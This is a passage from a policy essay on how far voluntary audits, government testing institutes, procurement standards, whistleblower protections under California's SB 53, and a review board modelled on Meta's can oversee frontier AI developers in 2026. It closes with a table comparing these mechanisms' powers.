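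A developer may also have no obligation to act on an evaluator's unwelcome conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. The conclusion could still be correct, but no law required Anthropic to gather better evidence before it released another model, Fable 5, a month later.

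METR's *Updates* lists a review, published on 5 November, of the same topic in Anthropic's August report. Repeated reviews give a company some reason to improve, since readers can see whether it makes the same mistake twice. This works best for a company that cares about its reputation among those readers.

Evaluators need money, but METR doesn't have to sell its reviews to developers because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does depend on developers for access, and according to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also given it free use of their models. Companies, in turn, worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

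### California's two audit laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer can pay such an auditor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

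The amendments in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have had courts presume in injury suits that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed that presumption and later dropped a planned state commission on AI standards, which was still in the version that the California Assembly analysed in the summer. Under the final text, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore use such an audit in its defence, but the injured person can still argue that the developer was careless.

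The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency. An auditor can't review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement. Its report must list faults, possible remedies and anything the auditor couldn't check. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

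Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the audit report to the audited company, and no one has to send it to the state or publish it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes an earlier version of the bill that barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

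| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory and the regulator | A possible fine or closure, though the regulator rarely trusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory and the regulator | A possible fine or closure |
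| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled by early October | Anthropic decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | The public, apart from narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |
| California's two laws | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer | Nothing automatic |

California's rules resemble the safeguards Gujarat had before the experiment, when auditors needed certification and could lose it. They include none of the four changes the researchers made. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor from 2028, but the way auditors earn their living could still make them lenient.

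A central fund for AI audits would be affordable. A levy of $10 million a year on each of the Accord's six signatories would raise $60 million a year, somewhat less than METR raised in six months. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because few organizations have enough expertise, and a developer might reasonably object to an auditor that advises a competitor. Legislators could let companies reject an auditor over a specific conflict of interest but not choose the replacement.

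### Government testing institutes

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, are public bodies, so they don't risk losing a client's fee when they report a poor result.

Government testing bodies such as US CAISI and UK AISI generally need a developer's permission to test a hosted model before its release. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes itself as one of the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both. Voluntary tests can still be useful. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

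Cooperation between developers and testing institutes works well when a fault is easy to fix and the developer wants to fix it. If testers found a danger that would take six months to fix, the developer could release the model anyway. The institutes might also hesitate to criticize the developer publicly, because they need its permission to test the next model.

Open-weight models are an exception, because the institutes can download and test them without asking the developer. Both have tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example. But by the time they can download a model, anyone else can too. The test results help defenders prepare for the model's abilities, though they come too late to stop its release.

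CAISI may have more influence than its voluntary agreements suggest. It is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5, so a developer has reason to take an unfavourable result seriously. Officials could use that influence without publishing the result or the standard they applied.

### Standards and public contracts

A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. The US standards institute, NIST, also publishes a framework for managing AI risks. Companies are generally not required to follow either.

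A standard becomes compulsory for a seller when an important customer insists on it. For example, a cloud computing company that wants to host US federal data generally needs a security authorization under the FedRAMP programme, which usually includes an assessment by an outside organization. Companies can refuse, but they lose the government's business. Agencies could similarly refuse to buy a model unless its developer published an independent audit and reported incidents to the people affected.

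The size of the contract limits what a buyer can demand. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion in profit from federal contracts. It would pay $200 million for extra testing to keep them, but it probably wouldn't accept a delay that cost it $4 billion in sales to other customers. Public purchasing therefore works better for requiring measures such as documentation and monitoring than for halting development. It also has little effect on a company that doesn't want to sell to the government.

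A government can also use its contracts to seek fewer restrictions on a model, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

Courts can also give a voluntary standard some force by using it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. This doesn't let an industry set its own legal duties. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

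If AI companies agreed on a weak standard for isolating test environments, a court could find that meeting it was not enough. A stronger standard would help an injured person show what a careful developer could have done. Either way, someone has to be harmed and sue before the standard has any legal effect.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal problems that an auditor never sees. They know which tests the company skipped and which warnings managers ignored, but they may lose their jobs or face a lawsuit for saying so.

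California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires large AI companies to protect whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) added protections to the state's Labor Code for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

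SB 53's protections for whistleblowers are narrow. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August 2026, a month before the company did. The law would probably not have protected the engineer, because the breach did not threaten mass casualties and the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. Other employment laws might have helped, but the engineer would have needed a lawyer to find out.

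Private evaluators aren't on the list either. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared, and a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets.

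The dismissals could make embedded evaluators less effective, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators. An evaluator with access to thousands of documents still needs employees to explain which ones matter. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, but the law might not protect an employee who later loses their job over such a conversation.

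Staff have changed company policy before. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, and the company dropped the threat. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation.

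Employees wrote another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. An open letter can show executives and legislators that a concern is widespread, and a large group of signatories is harder to punish than one person. But open letters usually contain no confidential evidence, and nobody has to answer them. Amodei's call for a slower pace in September came after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology. The timing suggests that staff may have influenced him, though he could have had other reasons.

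Whistleblowers are most useful when somebody can act on what they reveal. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could investigate a developer that had broken its own safety framework. But if an employee revealed that the framework itself was inadequate, the attorney general might have no violation to pursue.

### A company-funded review board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), written by one of the board's founding members, recommends the board as a model for AI. The board has 21 members from around the world. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own.

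The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta because the company has committed to following them. In one case, Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and restored it after the board overturned the removal. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, but a committee publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to them. Meta remains the only company that funds the board.

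The founding member believes this funding has not compromised the board's independence, but wants an industry-wide fund to pay for such bodies. Like the central fund in Gujarat, it would prevent any single company from threatening the reviewers' income.

Restoring one video costs Meta almost nothing. A similar board for AI could probably decide whether a developer had wrongly closed a customer's account. But if it ordered the developer to abandon a model that had cost billions of dollars, the company would have a strong reason to change the board's rules. Meta's board also reviews decisions after the company has made them, while an AI board would have to anticipate harm, as the founding member acknowledges.

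### Stricter rules from elsewhere

A country without binding rules may benefit from rules made elsewhere. If a large market has strict rules and making two versions of a product is expensive, a company may follow those rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU.

Frontier models fit this description in some respects. A developer that improves its training or security to satisfy the European Commission usually protects customers in other countries too. The Fable 5 directive had a similar effect, because a ban on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

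Rules about release spread less reliably, because a developer can hold a model back in one market and sell it in the rest. A company's reports to a European regulator may also stay confidential, and people outside Europe may have no right to use European courts. A foreign government won't necessarily protect them either, since it has its own citizens and companies to consider.

Legislators also copy each other. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Copying makes it easier for companies to comply, but it spreads mistakes, such as SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

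### Which functions can these mechanisms supply?

The table compares the mechanisms on the five functions of binding oversight.

| Mechanism | Legal duty | Information | Power to stop | Penalty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the developer pays for | None in California; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | What the developer shows the auditor | None | None | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
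| Embedded evaluators | None | Extensive, with the developer's consent | None | Bad publicity | None |
| Government testing institutes | None | With consent, except for open-weight models | None | None | None |
| Standards and public contracts | Contract terms, for companies that sell to the government | What the buyer demands | The buyer can refuse the model but can't prevent its release | Lost sales | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
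| Whistleblowers under SB 53 | Developers must not retaliate | What employees know | None | Possible legal action for retaliation | For the employee only |
| A board like Meta's | None; the company's own promise | What the company shares | Only over individual decisions | None | Reversal of a decision |
| Strict law in another country | Binding in that country | Reports to its regulator | In that market, with occasional effects elsewhere | Imposed there | Mostly for people there |

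These mechanisms are best at providing information. Auditors might learn almost as much as a regulator if they were paid from a common fund, worked inside the company, and could talk to staff who were safe to speak. If government agencies bought models only from developers that accepted such audits and published the results, refusing would also cost developers money. Injured people could use the results in court, which would provide part of the remedy.

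This combination would need some legislation, because companies are unlikely to set up a fund that takes away their choice of auditor, and only a law can protect an employee the company wants to fire. The law could be much narrower than a licensing regime. It would suit people who distrust both AI companies and a government that can block their products.

With only audits, standards and whistleblowers, nobody outside the company could stop a dangerous training run or release. A developer could voluntarily give its evaluators a veto, but it could also withdraw the veto once using it would hurt its business. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, and the company had made it only to itself and the public.
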